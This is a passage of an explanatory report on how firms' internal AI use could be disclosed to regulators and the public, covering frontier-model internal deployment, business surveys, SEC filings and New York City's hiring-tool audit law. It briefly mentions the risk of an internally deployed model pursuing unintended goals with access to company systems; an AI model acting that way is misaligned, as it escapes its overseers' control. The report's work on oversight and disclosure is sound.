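# Making firms' internal use of AI visible to regulators and the public

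## What is internal AI use, and why is it hard to see from outside?

Internal AI use, or internal deployment, means that a firm runs an AI system in its own operations, whether or not outsiders can also use it. For example, a bank might score loan applicants with a machine-learning model, or an AI company might use an unreleased model to write code for its next one. The firm that builds a system is its developer, and the firm that uses it is its deployer. An AI company is usually both, while a bank that bought its scoring model from a vendor is only a deployer.

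The bank and the AI company are examples of two kinds of internal use that have little in common except that they happen out of view. The bank's model makes, or helps to make, consequential decisions, which are decisions that seriously affect a person, such as those on hiring, credit, insurance, housing or medical care. Any firm that hires or lends can use AI this way. The AI company is automating AI research, which means using AI to do parts of the work of building AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Here the concern centres on a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A wrongly refused loan harms one identifiable person, while the harms people fear from automated AI research would fall on the public at large, and many are still predictions.

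Researchers who study AI companies often define the term more narrowly. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) limit it to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026) object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company while outside customers use them too. They instead define it by task, counting models that do AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models or maintain the company's core infrastructure. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026) count unreleased models, as well as in-house versions of released ones that have extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

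### A refused loan and an unreleased model

Suppose that a bank uses a model to score loan applicants from their answers on a form and their credit files, then refuses everyone below a cutoff. The bank sends each refused applicant a letter, which may give reasons without revealing whether a person or a model arrived at them. The applicant cannot run the model again with a different income to see what changes. Refused applicants don't know one another, so a pattern across them shows up only in the bank's records. An employer that ranks job applicants by machine can tell them even less, since unsuccessful candidates may hear nothing, though New York City now requires employers to warn candidates about some of these tools.

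The example from AI research is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of the model's abilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got the model on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced it on April 7, so Delaney and colleagues refer to "at least six weeks" of internal use before the official announcement. By April, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company was using the model for research and development, model training and security, in some cases without a person following its work closely.

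Outsiders learned of Mythos before the announcement only through a mistake. On March 26, the *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2026) revealed in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft blog post about the model was in an unsecured, searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software, closed the store to searches and confirmed that some early customers were trying the model. By then, Anthropic's own staff had had access to it for thirty days.

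Those early customers also show why the dispute over definitions matters. If internal use means use by the developer alone, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal model some time before the leak, when the company had not yet told the public that it existed. A rule with that definition would have stopped covering the model just as it became most interesting.

Companies can use a model internally for much longer than six weeks before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. Delaney and colleagues, who give that figure, think the usual gap has shortened since but could widen again, because a company whose model speeds up AI research may prefer not to share that advantage with competitors. Some models may never be released. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software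 flaws.

### Why product rules miss both

Product safety rules tend to protect the buyer, and they apply around the time of sale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the usual testing of AI models before release with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. These products mainly endanger the customer, so it makes sense to test them before the customer gets them. A powerful AI model can also hurt people who never bought it, even before release. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue unintended goals while it has access to the company's systems. Tests just before launch don't address these earlier risks.

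The bank's loan applicant is unprotected for a different reason. The vendor may well have sold the bank its model, but a law that protects buyers protects the bank, not the applicant. The bank might be content with a model that wrongly turns away some good borrowers, provided its total losses fall.

Products on sale also give regulators information, whether or not the company cooperates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources: the launch itself, reports from users, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them or reveals by accident. The paper is about AI companies, but most of its list also applies to the bank, since researchers can't buy access to its scoring model and magazines don't review it.

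A launch also gives regulators a date. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A model that stays inside the company may never reach that deadline. The EU's AI Act may still apply to it, because the act also covers systems that a firm puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this wording could cover a good deal of internal use, but they say the key boundaries are untested. There may also be no single moment when an internal system goes from experiment to deployment, because staff retrain it, connect it to more tools and come to rely on it over time.

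Internal AI use is hard to see partly because regulators have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, its training data and the model itself, but an official who had never heard of the model would have no reason to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. The gap in AI law narrowed in 2025, when California and New York passed laws that explicitly mention internal use.

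### Who wants to know, and who gets told

People want this information for different reasons. A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know whether a model made the decision and how to contest it. Workers want to know whether software ranks them. An investor may care whether a company's statements about AI match its operations, and what liabilities its use of AI brings. A banking or insurance regulator needs to know whether a model breaks existing rules.

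People want early warning, above all, from information about how much AI research AI already does. Delaney and colleagues argue that detailed reports on this could give governments and the public a leading indicator of faster progress. Researchers outside the companies want figures they can use to test the companies' claims. METR argues more broadly that companies developing powerful models in secret impose risks on people without their knowledge or consent, and that the public has a right to know enough to give its views or prepare.

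No single document serves all these people, and some of the information is dangerous or commercially valuable in the wrong hands. Firms can therefore share information with three audiences. Public disclosure is open to anyone. Confidential reporting goes to a government body that may not publish it in full. A firm can also give an independent assessor, which is an outside organisation, access to non-public information to check the firm's claims.

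Delaney and colleagues would split a single report into a public summary and a confidential annex for regulators. The summary would include evidence on whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. The annex would include details of the company's defences against malicious employees, because publishing them would help such employees evade those defences. Charnock and colleagues also want a high-level public report, with the sensitive detail going to regulators or to evaluators such as METR. Similarly, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut passages from the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* that it thought would help people misuse AI or expose trade secrets. It promised to show the missing text to some external reviewers, who would also comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

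Under these arrangements, the public gets the least information. An assessor may see far more, but often at the firm's invitation. When a government receives reports in confidence, everyone else has to trust that officials read them.

### Five conditions for a disclosure that works

A disclosure works only if all of the following hold:

1. The firm knows of the use.
2. The rule covers it.
3. The firm reports it truthfully.
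4. Someone can check the report.
5. Someone acts on it.

A firm may not know what AI it uses. A large bank, for example, can buy software from dozens of vendors without anyone keeping a list of which packages contain a model. AI companies may not have such a list either. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when developers have to build an inventory of their internal models.

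A rule's wording determines which uses it covers. The California and New York laws call for developers to review their safeguards when they decide to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines how much use is extensive.

Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can test what it reports, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use against the company later. This seems optimistic. Regulators can use that record to catch a false statement only if the facts that contradict it also come out, and for internal use, the company holds those facts.

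Even extensive disclosure can leave outsiders with little to check. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. One of its important conclusions, that the model was not close to replacing the company's own researchers, rests mainly on staff's experience of using the model extensively in their daily work. Anthropic calls the conclusion a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. The company admits that it is "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this judgement legible, and outsiders have no way to test it.

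The condition that someone must act comes from research on targeted transparency, meaning laws that make organisations publish standardised facts to reduce a particular risk. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil analysed eighteen such policies, including corporate financial reports, nutrition labels and school report cards, and concluded that they often fail or backfire. An earlier paper by the same three and Elena Fagotto, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), describes how these policies work as an "action cycle". A law produces new information, and users notice it, weigh it and change what they do. The organisation then notices the change, weighs it and responds. The cycle can break at any step. The policy counts as effective only if the organisation's response significantly advances the law's aim, so a law can change behaviour and still be ineffective.

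Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners moved towards restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. But labels on hazardous substances in workplaces achieved little, in part because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change their conditions. People applying for loans or jobs are often in a position more like that of the workers than the diners. Learning that a model made the decision doesn't help a loan applicant much if every other bank uses a similar model.

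Individuals don't have to act on disclosures without help. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) stress the role of third parties, who translate complicated disclosures for ordinary people or apply political pressure. They also warn that firms may try to look compliant, or may improve the measured figure without fixing the underlying problem.

This research applies imperfectly to internal AI use. It covers information that governments force organisations to give to the public, and many of the successes it describes depend on customers who can go elsewhere. When a frontier developer reports to a state agency in confidence, customers never see the report, so the agency itself has to act. A more hopeful finding is that disclosure can work before anyone has read it. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw their first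 figures.

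## What do business surveys and investor filings reveal?

Two sources of information on firms' AI use are older than any AI disclosure law: surveys by statistical agencies and financial regulators, and public companies' reports to their investors. The surveys show roughly how many firms use AI, without naming them. Investor reports come from named companies but seldom describe what those companies do with AI.

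### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses. It sends the questionnaire to one of six groups of 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives it about every twelve weeks. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees reported using AI, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to the table of Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use it more. The programmer Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an average of about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI over the six surveys to early October.

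These rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts with simple tasks like drafting emails. A manufacturer that used AI only to sort job applications could truthfully have answered no. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the national rate rose from just under 10% in September to over 17% in November. At large firms, it rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Most of that rise probably comes from the new question.

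The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order. The form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The change seems to have made little difference so far. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

Whether a survey counts firms or workers also matters. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three American surveys for the Federal Reserve: the Census survey, one that asks individuals about their own use of generative AI, and one that asks senior executives about their firms. The Census Bureau's researchers have also published a version of their rate that weights each firm by its number of employees. All the figures below come from a period of about five months.

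| Measure | Period | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | just under 10% | Allen |
| US firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
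| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Weighting matters because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Allen thinks the biggest reason the surveys disagree is probably that they count different things and sample different groups. But weighting raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below 78%, which suggests that it explains only a small part of the gap.

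Allen suggests several possible reasons why executives report more AI use than the Census Bureau finds. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. People used to the old Census question may still report only substantial uses. Non-response could also matter, since Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions. Other surveys of executives also find high rates of AI use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

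In the EU, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The 2025 figure excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, so it isn't comparable with the American one. It is also getting old. In Finland, one of the heaviest users, the rate rose 17 points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

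Eurostat's survey has a more serious gap for anyone interested in consequential decisions, because it leaves out banks, insurers and hospitals. The list of covered industries in its notes for 2024, which EU Reporter republished, does not include finance or health care.

A separate EU poll came closer to covering decisions about people. It asked about "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign work or judge performance, with or without AI. The poll found that 42% of small and mid-sized firms used AI or such software, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Of those firms, 36% used these tools to monitor performance and productivity.

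### Asking the banks

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British financial firms, run their own survey. The latest edition, published on October 26, 2026, found that 86% of firms used AI, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. In the Census survey in May, 34% of American finance and insurance businesses did. The two countries' banks may not differ much, since the American figure includes many small businesses, while 50 of the 118 British respondents in 2024 were UK banks.

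The British survey is also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes. Only about 100 firms completed it in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Firms that are keen on AI may be more willing to complete it.

Still, the Bank of England asks firms better questions about AI than the Census Bureau does. In the survey for its *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms also rated how much each use mattered to their business. The uses they rated highest were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, so some of the most important systems are in businesses that deal directly with the public.

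### What a survey can't show

A borrower cannot find out from any of these surveys whether a particular bank used a model. The Bank of England publishes only anonymous results, grouped by sector, and the Census Bureau keeps individual answers confidential. Both have good reason, because firms would probably answer less candidly, or not at all, if rivals and claimants' lawyers could read their answers.

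Publishing the firms' names would be of limited help because the questions are too coarse. The Census Bureau's detailed questionnaire asks about 15 business functions, including finance, human resources, and research and development. A firm that reports using AI in human resources might be using it to write job adverts or to reject applicants. The survey is even less useful for tracking AI research. A frontier developer whose models write most of its code gives the same answer as a small software firm that tried a chatbot once in the past fortnight.

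Firms may also give wrong answers in good faith. Staff can use free chatbots without the knowledge or approval of managers or the IT department, a practice known as shadow AI. In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* confirms that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. For example, a recruiter might paste CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best ten. The chatbot then affects who gets an interview, but the manager who fills in the Census form may never hear of it.

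About 10 to 11% of respondents told the Census Bureau that they did not know whether their business used AI. Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, since executives now report such high rates of AI use. This is plausible when surveys ask whether a firm uses AI at all, but executives may still not know about particular uses. An executive who knows about the company's official coding assistant may not know that a recruiter is using AI without approval.

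Bought software causes a similar problem. Suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms say they know their suppliers' systems well, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. In the 2024 survey, human resources had the largest share of bought-in AI, at 65%. Firms also expected "hidden" models, embedded in other products, to be among their fastest-growing risks.

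### What listed companies must tell investors

A company with publicly traded shares in the US must publish an annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and must report certain important events within four business days (Form 8-K). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, enforces these rules. Unlike a survey, these reports identify the company, and a false report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

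The annual report covers the company's business, its main risks and the trends that affect its results. No standard item deals specifically with AI, so AI use appears only if it falls under one of the general headings, and usually only if it is material.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For something that may or may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 2,000 good borrowers a year, and the bank loses $500 of profit on each. The total loss of $1 million a year would hardly matter to investors if the bank earns billions. The error could become material if it made a large fine or lawsuit likely, but the harm to the borrowers doesn't make it material by itself.

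Companies can sometimes leave even material facts unpublished. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes the company's other statements misleading. The SEC can still enforce its specific reporting requirements, but a company that says nothing about AI runs less risk of a shareholder lawsuit than one that boasts about it.

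In their 2024 annual reports, 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk, according to an analysis by the software company Arize AI cited in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). The same brief, from the Social Science Research Council, describes an academic study that found only superficial boilerplate about AI risks in the reports of Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies to ask for more detail. Companies have reasons to stay vague, because a general warning that AI may produce errors gives them some protection if errors later occur and reveals nothing to competitors.

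Strauss and colleagues also collected 7,856 Form 8-K event reports about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. The reports overwhelmingly covered commercial matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results, and rarely covered safety. The researchers used a small language model to classify the tone of the reports with enough text, and about two-thirds were classed as positive. This measure is crude, because a positive report can still disclose a risk, but the result is consistent with the rest of the evidence. The biggest companies rarely used the form for AI. Amazon filed 14 such reports in almost three years, and Microsoft filed 10.

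### Claiming too much and admitting too little

The SEC's early AI cases were about AI washing, in which companies claim to use AI when they don't, or exaggerate what it can do. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 in penalties. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into machine-learning models to choose investments, but it had no such system. In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

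Shareholders also sue over such claims. Strauss and colleagues count 7 securities class actions over misleading AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. They call this growth "near exponential", but three numbers are weak evidence for that.

These cases discourage exaggeration, but they don't expose hidden use. A lender that lets a model decide which applicants to refuse, and doesn't mention it, has made no claim for the SEC to disprove. The agency may be widening its interest. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief said in October 2026 that staff were looking out for fraud by companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. It isn't clear whether this extends to concealment, since overstating AI use is also improper disclosure.

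Strauss and colleagues want explicit rules modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule requires companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days and to describe in every annual report how they manage cyber risks. The brief credits the rule, along with strong enforcement, with making reports faster and easier to compare.

For AI, they propose that the SEC first issue guidance on which incidents are material, then add an AI item to Form 8-K. A company would have to file when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on its business, for example if a model mispriced loans or an error forced it to compensate many customers. Changing models would not by itself require a filing. Companies would also monitor figures such as loan refusal rates, and unusual movements could prompt them to check whether they had something to report.

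The proposed annual section is more relevant to internal use. It would cover how a company uses AI in its products and operations, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which suppliers the company depends on. Standard machine-readable labels would let analysts compare companies. If companies filled in the section properly, outsiders could learn, for example, that a named insurer relies on a model for claims. But the proposal keeps the materiality test, so companies could still leave out systems that have very little effect on profits, even if those systems greatly affect the people they are used to assess.

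### Private companies and Anthropic's S-1

Most employers, landlords and small lenders never sell shares to the public, so none of these reporting duties apply to them. Very large companies can also stay private. The US JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold at which a company must start reporting from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 in total or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees who received shares as pay don't count, and a fund that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the investors behind such funds, narrowing the exemption for employees, and limiting how much a company can raise privately before it must report.

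Private companies are still subject to the rules against fraud, but they don't have to publish regular reports. The main examples given were OpenAI and Anthropic, which together with xAI raised over $50 billion in venture capital in 2025.

Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the registration statement an American company normally files before first selling shares to the public. An S-1 describes the company's business, finances and risks, and anyone can read it. SEC staff review it and can ask for more detail, after which the company files an amended version. They don't inspect the company to test its claims, so the main safeguard is legal liability. If the final version contains a material falsehood or omits a required material fact, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A developer takes a smaller legal risk when it makes the same claim in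 a blog post.

Anthropic's filing does cover some internal use, including how much of the company's code its own models write. In the amended version of November 2026, the company also states that it has met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Both matter to investors because faster research could mean better products and greater risks. Investors may have less interest in how long staff used a model before its release or what it could access in the company's systems, and the standard form has no item for either.

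A public company must file annual, quarterly and event reports, so outsiders can compare its disclosures from year to year. How much these reports reveal depends partly on the company's other businesses. Anthropic's business is AI, so a large change in how it does research is likely to be material. Google's AI laboratory belongs to a group with enormous advertising revenue, so a similar change there could be easier to dismiss as immaterial.

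## Did New York's rules that employers announce their AI use work?

Surveys don't name firms, and investor filings rarely describe how firms use AI. New York has tried more directly to make employers announce their own use. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of some hiring software and to warn applicants about it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that plan mass layoffs whether automation played a part.

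The public has learned little from either rule. Few employers have posted audits, and no company answered yes in the first year of the layoff question. It is much harder to know how many employers are breaking the rules, because an employer with nothing to disclose looks the same from outside as one that is withholding a required disclosure.

### What the hiring law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Software that ranks CVs can qualify, but spam filters and spreadsheets do not.

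The law covers only screening, so it does not apply to software used to set pay or choose whom to dismiss. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job. The law therefore seems not to cover tools used to search online profiles for people to invite to apply.

Before an employer uses a covered tool, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must then post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool in the jobs section of its website, and keep both there for at least six months after it stops using the tool.

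At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. It can do this by email or post, in the job advert, or with a general notice on its website, which an applicant could easily miss. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

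The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though it notes that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by system, by applicant or by job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer much more.

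### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool picks 40 of the men and 24 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6, meaning the tool selects women 60% as often as men. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require testing for bias by age or disability.

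Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. The tool in the example would have to pick 32 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. The department's first draft rules, in September 2022, would have compared average scores instead, which can hide a large gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and every man scores 80 and every woman 70. The ratio of the averages is 0.875, which looks fine. But the median is 75, so every man is above it and no woman is. The ratio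 under the final rule is therefore zero, which is much more informative if the employer interviews the top half.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, if they explain why and still publish the group's other numbers.

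Several employers can also share one audit based on their combined data. An applicant to a bank may then read results that come mostly from other companies. If the bank uses a stricter cutoff or attracts different applicants, its own ratio could differ considerably.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

The council's definition covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and left the department to decide what that meant. Under the final rule of April 2023, a tool counts only if the employer uses its output in one of these ways:

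- with no other factors considered
- as one of several criteria, with more weight than any other
- to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

If an employer gives equal weight to a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion of the CV, it doesn't need to have the tool audited or notify applicants, because the score doesn't outweigh the opinion. The exception is when the score overrules the recruiter. If the employer raises the score's weight to 51%, it must do both, even though the software and the applicants are the same. *Null Compliance* similarly notes that two employers with identical models can have different duties because they organise hiring differently. Outsiders can't see those arrangements, and an employer that has never written down its weights may not know whether the duties apply either.

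The September 2022 draft also covered employers that used a tool's output to "modify" a conclusion, but the final rule kept only "overrule". If a recruiter ranks an applicant first, then sees a low score from the tool and moves the applicant down to fifth, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but arguably hasn't overruled it. The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", after comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups.

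The department did widen one part of the rule. Its first draft covered only software that developers had refined with certain standard testing methods, and the final version dropped that condition. So the final rule covers more kinds of software but fewer ways of using it. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can probably change how it describes its use of a tool more easily than it can change the tool.

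### 391 employers and 18 audits

Employers were slow to publish anything. In the September after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up audit results from only five companies.

*Null Compliance* describes a more systematic search done about five months after the law took effect. Its 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

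The counts don't prove large-scale lawbreaking, although they look like evidence of it. The study lists seven reasons why an investigator might find nothing, some of which are legal under the text of the law and the department's rules.

| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a covered tool | No |
| It uses a tool but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
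| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, since posts must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The study calls this situation null compliance because outsiders can't tell whether an employer failed to make a required disclosure or lawfully had nothing to disclose. The term doesn't imply that any particular employer broke or followed the law. Of the 373 employers with no visible audit, anywhere from none to all could be breaking it. To narrow that range, researchers would need to know how many New York employers use covered tools, but the study found no reliable figures even for hiring tools in general.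 The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI in human resources, but not how much weight they give it.

The audits that employers did post are hard to interpret too. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because most hiring tools meet that standard, or because employers with lower ratios decided not to publish. If ten employers commissioned audits and the five with ratios below 0.8 didn't publish theirs, the public would see only the five favorable ones.

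Employers have good reason to behave this way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, would normally have to pursue a complaint to get such figures. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives the agency, and any rejected applicant's lawyer, a reason to investigate, while staying quiet risks only a city fine if somebody notices. The law therefore leaves honest employers with bad results worse off than those that publish nothing.

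The law was meant to work partly by letting applicants avoid employers with biased tools. To judge a tool, applicants would need something to compare its audit with. No law makes employers publish the same ratios for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a tool's ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat the same group better or worse. The investigators also found that the published documents were often hard to find and use.

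### The state's audit of the city

The city could have found out more than the students did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. The department received very few complaints, which isn't surprising, since an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that the employer used a tool.

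People who did want to complain might not have got through. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies. They told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

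The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. These are only suspicions, and one company may account for several of them. Even so, the gap suggests that the department's reviewers missed a good deal. They hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

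The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the quality of the reviews. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. The department's review could therefore find flawed audits but not missing ones, and the Comptroller's 17 potential violations exclude any by employers that posted no audit.

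The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But most test complaints were misdirected, and the department had reviewed only companies with published audits, so the lack of evidence isn't reassuring.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, better tracking of complaints, staff training, and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These recommendations were the most likely to uncover employers that had disclosed nothing.

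It isn't clear how far the department's powers go. *Null Compliance* contends that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask a large employer with no posted audit which hiring software it uses and how, a question that outside researchers can't make an employer answer.

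Enforcement may soon get tougher. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement, backed by more money and staff. But the new leadership's early priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an August review of the hiring law, mentions no fine against any employer but warns that "quiet enforcement activity should not be read as low exposure".

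The city council has meanwhile ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

### The question on the layoff form

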